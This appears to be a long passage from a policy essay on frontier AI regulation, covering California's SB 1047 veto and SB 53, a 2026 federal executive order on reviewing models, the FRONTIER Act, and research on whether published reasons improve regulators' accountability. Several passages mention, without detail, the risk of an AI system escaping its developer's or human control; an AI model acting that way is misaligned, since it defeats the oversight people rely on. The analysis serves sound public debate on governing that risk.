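- **Adaptability:** The technology was changing quickly, and the rules had to keep pace with it.

He also worried about curtailing innovation, but gave this only part of a sentence. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave regulation to the federal government.

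Wiener complained that the message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (Office of Senator Wiener). The objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones does imply that the bill should cover more models, whereas the objection about basic functions is a reason to regulate less. A governor who prefers to regulate uses rather than models can consistently hold both views. But that approach suits some dangers much less well than others, because someone trying to make a biological weapon can use an ordinary chatbot, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control may do so before anyone has deployed it.

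By the standard the European court set in *Pfizer*, the veto message was adequate on policy but weak on science. Newsom explained what he wanted from a law, but he cited no study to support his prediction about small models and did not discuss the arguments of Hinton, Bengio or anyone else who had warned him. In objecting to the bill's lack of adaptability, he also overlooked a provision that would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, although the $100 million minimum would have stayed.

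### From the veto to SB 53

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with Li and other researchers on new rules. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It did not endorse any bill but recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation.

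The experts only partly agreed with Newsom's objection about size. They thought a computing threshold worked best in combination with other measures, but they considered it the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost. They also reported that evidence had grown since their March draft that AI models could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that developers could lose control of their models.

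Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its authors dealt with his four objections very unevenly:

| Objection | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only large models | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | The same computing threshold, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
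| It ignores how people use a model | Covered a model whatever its use | Covers a model whatever its use |
| It lacks evidence | No official expert study came first | Draws on the June 2025 report and requires companies to report incidents |
| It may not keep pace | An agency could change the computing threshold | An agency may only recommend changes to the legislature each year |

The first two objections therefore apply to SB 53 about as much as they did to SB 1047, and the fourth arguably applies more. The biggest changes concerned matters Newsom had not singled out. The new law has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement, no Board of Frontier Models and no compulsory audits, which legislators removed from an earlier draft. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally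 within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

A reader of the veto message would have expected SB 53 to focus on risky uses and to cover small models too. The burden on AI companies seems to explain the difference between the two bills better than Newsom's stated objections do. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since legislators wrote SB 53 and had to bargain with many people besides him. But legislators who treat a veto message as a complete list of what to fix may change the wrong parts of a bill.

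The message influenced SB 53 more through its concessions. Newsom had written that safety protocols must be adopted and that California might need to act alone, so he could not easily veto a lighter bill that followed the advice of experts he had chosen. No law required him to commission that advice, but he had publicly committed in the message to finding an alternative, and Wiener could hold him to that commitment.

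### Lack of evidence as a reason to wait

Newsom's demand for evidence is the objection that regulators elsewhere are most likely to reuse. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenge it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy should rest on evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to release. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and some have never happened before. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research. The researchers conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

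SB 1047's audits and 72-hour incident reports would have given the state some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing. The lack of evidence was a reasonable objection to making companies liable or forbidding a release, since those measures are costly if the danger turns out to be small, but it was a poor objection to requiring incident reports. Newsom could not approve the reporting rules alone, however, because a California governor can strike out individual items only when they spend money. He had to judge the bill as a whole and then ask for the reporting rules separately, which is roughly what happened.

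Rules that produce evidence have limits too. A company can report an incident in terms that reveal little, and a government can keep collecting reports instead of making a decision. Congress did something like this in 1978 when it paid for another study of antibiotics in animal feed. To guard against this, an official who thinks the evidence is insufficient should say in advance what finding would be enough, who will look for it and by when. Newsom named the people who would look but did not say what finding would be enough. Even so, he did better than the EPA in 2003, which only listed what scientists did not know about climate change.

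One source of evidence Newsom relied on has since become less useful to outsiders. His veto message mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Officials later told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

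### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining powerful models before release. It works in three steps:

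1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", using a classified test and a classified threshold.
2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

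Developers do not have to take part. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing and creates no right enforceable against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find a danger. The test also covers only cyberattacks. If an expert warned that a model might evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, nobody would have the job under the order of assessing that danger.

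The administration could also compel developers to restrict access to their models. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of that model.

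The government was more cautious than many experts about Anthropic's models. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, which turned out to involve a narrow way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same thing. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. His letter is a useful record of these promises, but they do not explain why the models were too dangerous on 12 June and safe enough 18 days later.

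Outsiders know even less about how the government will clear models in future. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the voluntary reviews. The order did not classify this document, but an official told reporters that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026)).

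Keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend, because publishing the hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify not telling the public which officials decide, what kinds of danger they consider or how a company can object.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only, since any company that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, and the order invokes none. The informal arrangement therefore gives the administration some of the control of a licensing system without a statute that would require it to explain itself. A company that agrees to delay a release has no refusal to challenge in court. Novavax was in a similar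 position when it narrowed its vaccine application at the FDA's request.

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released, contained nine requests and asked for an answer within 30 days. The senators wanted to know:

- what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, and which officials decide
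- whether independent experts can take part in the testing
- how a company can present evidence or appeal
- when the government will lift a restriction
- how officials record the changes they ask companies to make
- how the government will avoid interrupting customers' access and pushing them towards Chinese models

These are good questions, but nearly all of them concern restrictions. The senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about dangerous capabilities, yet they never asked it to explain a decision not to restrict a model. When the administration approved GPT-5.6, it judged any remaining risk acceptable, and publishing its reasons would have let outside experts check that judgement. The Center for American Progress likewise wants disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model, but not when a president declines to.

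No law obliges the administration to answer the letter. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but senators in the minority cannot do so on their own. The White House has also added to its voluntary arrangements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls in late September. Because the companies made the promises, experts cannot use the commitment to demand an answer from the government.

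### Which agency could anyone petition?

Someone who wants a written answer from the federal government might file a petition for rulemaking, since an agency that denies one must normally say why. But an agency can make only the rules Congress has authorized. If experts petitioned for safety tests on frontier models, an agency without the power to require them could correctly deny the petition in one sentence. The EPA lost in *Massachusetts v. EPA* because the Clean Air Act did cover greenhouse gases. No federal statute gives any agency comparable power over dangerous AI models in general.

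The best-known AI petition to receive a full answer addressed a much narrower problem: deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. The consumer group Public Citizen filed it with the Federal Election Commission in July 2023. Federal law already forbids candidates from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent, and Public Citizen wanted a rule confirming that this ban covers deceptive AI content. The commissioners had split evenly over an earlier version of the petition, but this time they agreed to ask for public comments and received thousands.

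In September 2024, 14 months after the petition and less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the commission declined to write a rule. It explained in a short interpretation that the law applies to fraud by any technology, so a special rule for AI was unnecessary, and that it could deal with particular deepfakes as complaints arrived. Public Citizen got the confirmation it wanted, but not a detailed rule about what counts as deceptive. Neither the interpretation nor a rule would have reached most deepfakes, because the statute covers only candidates and people working for them, and only Congress could extend it to others, such as anonymous pranksters.

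The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has broader powers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, petitioned it in February 2020 for rules on the commercial use of AI. In 2022 the FTC asked for comments on possible rules about data collection and automated decisions, but it never proposed any. In March 2023 another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked it to investigate OpenAI and halt new releases of its GPT models. This request came closer to the dangers that worry frontier AI researchers, but it was a request for enforcement, so under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would presumably not have reviewed a refusal.

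A petitioner could argue that releasing an uncontrollable model is an unfair practice because it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury they cannot avoid. The FTC would probably reply that Congress never meant it to decide which AI models may exist. The Supreme Court has become much more receptive to that kind of argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to show clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

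Export controls are the one power that the government has clearly used against a frontier model, but they are a poor target for a petition. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted them from most of the APA, including the right to petition, the duty to explain a denial and ordinary judicial review. If the Commerce Department refused or ignored a petition to use export controls on a model, the APA would not entitle the petitioner to reasons. The right to petition for a rule probably does not cover the NSA's decisions about which models to examine either, because it excludes military functions.

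### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the House would give the government explicit powers over frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models above the same computing threshold as SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk similarly, as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

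The bill would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation. These verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The developer would have to describe how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill would not oblige the developer to follow the recommendations.

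If a verifier decides that a model's safeguards are so poor that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, "for consideration of an emergency order". The Secretary "may" then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and main reasons. The Secretary must publish it, with any secrets removed, and send it to four congressional committees.

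The bill does not require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act on a referral. It sets no deadline for considering one and does not require the Secretary to reply to the verifier or tell Congress that a referral arrived. The Secretary must report to Congress twice a year on the use of these powers, but the required contents cover orders and court cases, not referrals the Secretary did not act on. Courts could review an order, but *Chaney* would probably shield a refusal from review, because the bill gives the Secretary discretion and never requires an order. At most, a court might hold that the Secretary must consider the referral.

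This omission is odd because the bill does require reasons for some other kinds of inaction. If the Secretary refuses a company's request to lift an order, the company must receive a written explanation. If the Secretary lets an order lapse, Congress must be told why. The Under Secretary must review the bill's size thresholds every two years and publish the basis for any decision not to raise them. The first and third of these duties protect companies that want less regulation. The second gives a cautious Secretary a small incentive never to issue an order, since there would then be no lapse to explain.

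The public might not learn about a referral either. Verifiers who find that an earlier assessment is no longer valid must file an extra report within seven days, addressing whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. But the bill requires companies to publish only the regular reports, and the public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the documents that the Under Secretary receives. State attorneys general can sign up to receive referrals, so some officials outside Washington would know. They could sue a company for failing to hire a verifier or for blocking the verifier's access, but could not order the company to stop using a dangerous model.

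Under section 8, the Secretary's emergency powers would be the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could step in. There is a good reason for this rule, since it would prevent another sudden shutdown like Anthropic's, with no published finding and no clear route of appeal. But it also makes the Secretary's silence more serious. In the EU, by contrast, national authorities would keep some powers of their own after the AI Office closed an alert.

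Congress could close the gap by giving the Secretary seven days either to issue an order or to send written reasons to the verifier and the four committees. The bill already lets the Secretary attach a classified annex when notifying them of an order, and the same arrangement would work for a refusal. The main objection is that verifiers may refer too many cases. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, so it has a reason to refer when in doubt. But only a handful of companies are large enough to need a verifier, and Congress would want to know if the Secretary were receiving so many warnings of imminent catastrophe about them that answering became a burden.

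The bill would do more for petitioners. It would require the Under Secretary to write rules on subjects including developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers, under the part of the APA that contains the right to petition. Experts could therefore petition for stronger minimum standards, and the department would have to explain any refusal. A court could review the refusal if somebody had standing to sue, and could compare the department's reasons with the topics the rules must cover "at a minimum," such as cybersecurity and incident response.

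A petition to lower the computing threshold would fail, because the Under Secretary may only raise it. Even if researchers showed that a smaller model was dangerous, which was Newsom's worry in 2024, the department could truthfully reply that it had no power to cover that model. A more promising petition would ask for a rule requiring officials to log each referral and send the verifier a written reply. The bill authorises any rules "reasonably necessary" to run the system of verifiers, which includes the duty to refer. The rule could not limit the Secretary's final say over emergency orders, so the department might argue that even a duty to reply goes too far.

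The bill would also displace much of what resulted from California's veto. It would forbid states to impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists SB 53 and statutes in New York and Illinois among the laws the sponsors have in mind.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won control in the November elections and take over in January. Even an energy bill that had passed the Senate was in trouble by late November, partly because Republicans who had lost their seats were leaving Washington (Political Wire, *Outlook for the Bipartisan Reform Bill Darkens*, 2026). Any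 bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

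## Do published reasons improve later accountability?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary ignore a verifier's warning about a dangerous model without explaining why. Requiring an explanation could help in three ways: officials who expect to give reasons might decide more carefully, outsiders might use the published reasons to judge the decision later, and criticism might lead someone to correct the decision or penalise the official. A duty to give reasons can achieve one of these without the others. For example, the FDA's memos on aducanumab let outsiders judge the approval, but no court or legislature reversed it. Researchers have studied the first effect far more than the other two, mostly in laboratories.

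### Better decisions

Psychologists usually study accountability by asking people to make a judgement and telling some of them that they will have to justify it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found many desirable effects. The most common was that people took longer to decide. But most of the experiments were laboratory studies of students, and the effects were consistently smaller among professionals.

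An older review explains when the extra time is well spent. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that people become more self-critical only if they learn that they must justify themselves before they form an opinion. The audience also matters. It should:

- have views that the decision-maker does not know
- care about accuracy
- care about how people reach a decision, and not just about the result
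- be reasonably well informed
- have a legitimate reason to ask

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the first of these conditions, along with the timing, on 325 people. The participants gave their opinions on four controversies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to defend their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they did not know, while others answered in confidence. Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their opinions towards the listener's. Those facing a listener with unknown views considered more sides of the question if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. People who expected to defend a position they had already taken mostly looked for arguments in its favour.

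Regulators often work under the worse conditions, because they usually know what their minister or president wants and their staff often write the reasons after the decision. When President Trump called the AI warnings exaggerated, every official who might have had to answer them learned his view. Officials also answer to several audiences. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that this should in principle make them think in more complex ways, but that too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis".

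In a Dutch study, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), 86 students and 77 professional regulators read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation and judged how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Both groups were harsher if they read the incriminating half last. But almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with eight per cent of the students.

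Telling some of these participants that others would assess their judgements made no difference, apparently because many missed the instruction. The researchers then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. This group remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes, but was no better at weighing the two sides. An official who expects to post a paragraph on a website may feel much less pressure than someone about to face a room of colleagues. The benefit is uncertain even in the laboratory. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), having to justify a judgement made people less confident but no more accurate.

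### Writing the reasons first

Few experiments test written reasons as such. The most useful is by John Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar who recruited 145 serving judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, describes the case they decided. Three men on a motorcycle robbed a woman, who chased them in her car and hit them, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter. Half of them also learned that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which was legally irrelevant. Some judges decided at once, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. Their average prison sentences were:

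| Procedure | Judges not told of the bribe | Judges told of the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons seems to have removed most of the bias. But each group had only about 25 judges, and the reduction was significant only at the ten per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The one-minute wait worked about as well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from stopping to think, which an agency could require of its officials without publishing anything.

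Liu also tested publicity. In a separate group of about 50 judges, he told some that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously, and he detected no effect. The test was weak because nobody would have known which judge had written which decision.

The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), adds an experiment that matters more for regulators. When judges made a decision and left someone else to write the reasons, as many do with their clerks, their biases grew stronger. Large agencies often work the same way, with staff and lawyers writing a document to support a decision that a senior official has already made. A duty to publish reasons won't change this practice unless it also specifies who must write them and when.

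Giving reasons may do even less to counter political loyalty. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, asked 4,679 Americans about a highway bill and told them that either their own party or the other one supported it. Support was about 30 percentage points higher when their own party backed the bill. This gap did not change when people were asked to explain their view in a few sentences before choosing, but it fell to about 19 points when they were first asked to estimate the bill's costs and benefits in money. The researchers suggest that people who only had to give reasons could give a vague but plausible one.

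Writing reasons helped more when the problem was inattention to numbers. In another of their experiments, with 1,171 people, support for a crop insurance programme was almost the same whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Writing reasons first widened the difference by ten points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 1,975 people, describing the same choice as a loss instead of a gain changed the share of people who gambled by 28 points. Writing reasons reduced this effect by about four points, which could easily be chance.

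These participants were members of the public, who had less expertise than officials and less at stake. Still, the highway result is a warning for AI policy, where an official's superiors may have taken sides before seeing the evidence. A cost-benefit analysis would be hard to require, because nobody can put a credible price on the chance of losing control of an AI system. A regulator could instead state on a standard form which of the experts' findings it accepts and what tests it relied on. Nobody has tested whether this would work as well as the arithmetic did, but it would make vague reasons harder to give.

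### Whether outsiders can trust what they read

Published reasons help a later critic only if they are accurate, and several experiments suggest that they often leave out what influenced the decision-maker. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, and most say that such cases hardly affect them. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a realistic file and found that precedent influenced them considerably. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges swayed by an improper factor could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

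Regulators also have an incentive to hide their motives because a court may strike down a decision that rests on the wrong kind of reason. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that American agencies present policy choices about toxic chemicals as if science had settled them, partly because judges defer to them on science. Her evidence came from case histories, so it does not show how common the practice is. But it describes a real drawback of judicial review, since a court that tries to keep politics out of a decision may only lead the agency to leave politics out of its explanation.

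In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question well before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Court held that his explanation was contrived and sent the decision back, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question. As with aducanumab, critics needed the internal record to prove that the published reason was not the real one.

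Even an incomplete explanation is useful if it contains evidence that others can check, as the FDA's review files on antidepressants did. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner, who had worked at the agency, and his colleagues compared the files with medical journals. The FDA had considered 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. In the journals, 94 per cent appeared positive, because companies had left most of the failures unpublished or presented them as successes. When Turner and other colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in 2022, they found that journals had reported about half of the disappointing trials accurately, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs.

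Nobody can say how much the first study contributed to that improvement, since journals and legislators had also begun to demand that companies register their trials. The files also exposed the companies more than the FDA. But they show that outsiders can use detailed published analysis. Turner could count the trials again because the FDA had published its analysis of each one. He could not have done so from a statement that the agency had "carefully considered all the evidence".

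### What publicity did to the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on how publicity affects senior officials comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the Federal Reserve had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. It soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

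In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage recorded whether members disagreed with the interest rates Greenspan proposed, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. A later reader of the transcripts might therefore think the committee was more united than it was.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found a benefit as well. They used software to sort by topic what members said during Greenspan's 18 years as chairman. They then compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build and so should react more strongly to publicity. After the change, newcomers seemed better prepared. They covered more topics when they discussed the economy and cited more figures. But when the committee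 debated what to do, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects.

Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh these effects by measuring whether other members later took up the subjects a newcomer had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed conformity. That is plausible, but greater influence on discussion doesn't show that the committee made better interest rate decisions. The Federal Reserve also began announcing its rate decisions in February 1994, only months after the disclosure. Comparing newcomers with experienced members only partly separates the effects of the two changes, because the announcements could also have affected newcomers more.

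The Federal Reserve published transcripts of the whole discussion, which is more than most duties to give reasons require. An agency could instead publish its final reasons and any signed dissent while keeping the earlier argument private, which might preserve some of the preparation while reducing the conformity. The Federal Reserve's experience does not test that arrangement, but it suggests that officials who know their words will become public speak with later readers in mind, even when publication is five years away.

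### Boilerplate

Empty explanations are a more common problem than dishonest ones. British listed companies have had to follow a corporate governance code or explain their departures from it since the 1990s, so researchers have many explanations to study. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK: Is the Comply or Explain Approach Working?* (2010). More of the companies followed the code over time, but those that departed from it often gave a standard explanation that could have applied to any company. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that more than 60 per cent of departures from national codes lacked a sufficient explanation.

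Shareholders should be good readers of these statements, because they have money at stake and can sell their shares or vote against the directors. But Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found in *"Comply or Explain": Market Discipline and Non-Compliance with the Combined Code* (2006) that investors tended to tolerate departures from the code when the company was performing well, whatever explanation it gave. They seem to have relied on the share price instead of reading the reasons. Arcot and Bruno found separately that companies which departed from the code and explained themselves properly did better than the rest. The good explanations therefore contained useful information, which many investors appear to have ignored.

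The rise in compliance is encouraging, but a company that finds it awkward to explain a departure may follow a rule that does not suit it. Paskalev describes a similar effect in the EU, where institutions began deferring to their experts after *Pfizer*. A duty to explain therefore discourages good departures as well as poor ones. In AI regulation, such a duty would give considerable power to whoever writes the recommendations.

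Boilerplate answers seem most likely when nobody checks them. The European Systemic Risk Board's assessors rejected Denmark's first answers, whereas no British regulator at the time judged whether a company's explanation was good enough. Giving a competent reader the right to send an answer back would probably help more than lengthening the list of things an answer must contain.

### Coroners' warnings

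A duty to reply can also fail because people do not reply. When an inquest in England or Wales reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a report to any person or organisation that could reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The judiciary normally publishes the report and the reply online. This duty covers hospitals, companies, regulators and ministers, so it is about as close as any existing law comes to a general duty to answer warnings.

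*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France et al., 2023) examined 704 of these reports about medicines. The law required 1,245 replies from the recipients, but the judiciary's website had no copy of 630 (51 per cent). Some recipients may have replied without the reply reaching the website, so the true rate of non-response is probably lower, but the public still could not read those replies. A recipient that ignores a coroner faces no penalty. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of those who had not replied, which costs very little and may help.

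A government can reply promptly and definitely to a warning and still not do what it said it would. After a fire killed six people in Lakanal House, a London tower block, in 2009, the coroner wrote to the government in March 2013 under an earlier version of this duty. She recommended that it revise its guidance on fire safety in buildings. Eric Pickles, the minister responsible, replied that May that officials would review the guidance and expected to publish a new edition in 2016 or 2017. They had not published it when fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in June 2017, and nobody had been responsible for checking the review's progress in the four years since the letter. A public inquiry later used Pickles's letter to help establish what the department had known and promised.

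### What happens after a court sends a decision back

Courts can at least make an agency decide again. *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's study of many kinds of American federal agency decisions in the mid-1980s, found that after a court sent a case back, challengers won major changes about 40 per cent of the time. The history of *Chenery* would suggest a much lower rate, since the Commission in that case reached the same result with better reasons.

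William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) found that agencies managed to carry out their policies in about 80 per cent of cases where the D.C. Circuit had sent back a rule between 1985 and 1995. This is compatible with Schuck and Elliott's result, though the two seem to conflict. Schuck and Elliott included decisions about individual people and companies, which an agency can reverse without giving up a policy. Jordan looked only at rules, and an agency may change a rule substantially while still achieving what it wanted. His figure is probably the better guide to whether a court will change a regulator's general approach to AI.

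Both studies mainly concern cases in which an agency had acted. When an agency has refused to act, it can often repeat the refusal with more evidence, as the aviation regulator did over aircraft seats. A successful challenge may be less likely to lead to a major change in such cases, but neither study can confirm this. A change is also not always an improvement, since the EPA lost its full ban on chlorpyrifos after a successful challenge.

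### Does all this explaining slow regulators down?

Thomas McGarity, an administrative law scholar, argued in 1992 that judicial review had "ossified" American rulemaking. Agencies that feared losing in court spent years answering every conceivable criticism, so they made fewer rules and hesitated to revise old ones. This is the most serious objection to a wider duty to give reasons, because the duty is meant to discourage inaction but could cause it.

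Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using a large set of federal rules. They found that agencies still made rules fairly quickly and extra procedures did not generally cause delays. Their 2012 study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 also found little sign of ossification. McGarity had relied mostly on examples, so the Yackees' counts are better evidence of how long an ordinary rule takes.

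But the Yackees' method can measure only the rules that an agency proposed, not those it never started because it expected to lose in court. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found evidence of this in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After several defeats in court during the 1970s, NHTSA largely stopped writing new safety standards and turned to recalls, which judges seldom questioned. It was still relying on its recall powers in 2017, when it declined to restrict driver-assistance software in advance. The Yackees are probably right about routine rules, which make up most federal rules. NHTSA's history may be a better guide to the small minority that cost a powerful industry a lot of money, and rules on frontier AI would be among them.

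But the ossification complaint is largely about the burden of justifying action. If an agency also had to explain its refusals, inaction would lose part of its present advantage. Writing the explanations would still take staff time, so the net effect depends on how detailed they must be. An explanation like the EPA's five pages on coal mines would hardly slow an agency down, but compiling a file thorough enough to survive close judicial review might.

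### Carrying the results over to AI

The scientific panel seems an almost ideal reader for the EU AI Office's reasons, because it is well informed, cares about accuracy and has an official mandate to ask for them. But it fails Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown, since an official who has just read the panel's alert knows what it thinks. That official will probably be tempted to agree with the panel to avoid an argument, or to defend a decision already made. The office could reduce this temptation by having the deciding official write a short provisional view of the evidence before learning how the panel voted, and by publishing that view with the final reasons.

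The official should also write the reasons personally. Liu's finding about delegation matters more now than when he published it, because an official can decide in a minute and have a language model produce ten fluent pages of justification. Nobody appears to have tested whether this strengthens bias as leaving the reasons to a clerk did, but in both cases the official decides first and delegates the reasons afterward. Using a model would also make boilerplate much harder to spot, since it can fill an empty explanation with details from the case.

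Findings about accuracy apply least well to AI regulators. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) points out that earlier experiments mostly lasted a single session and used tasks with answers the researchers already knew. A regulator judging whether a model might escape human control has no known answer to check against, and may not find out for years whether it was right. Having to explain the decision might still help by making officials read the evidence more carefully, as the Dutch judges did, but it will not supply missing evidence.

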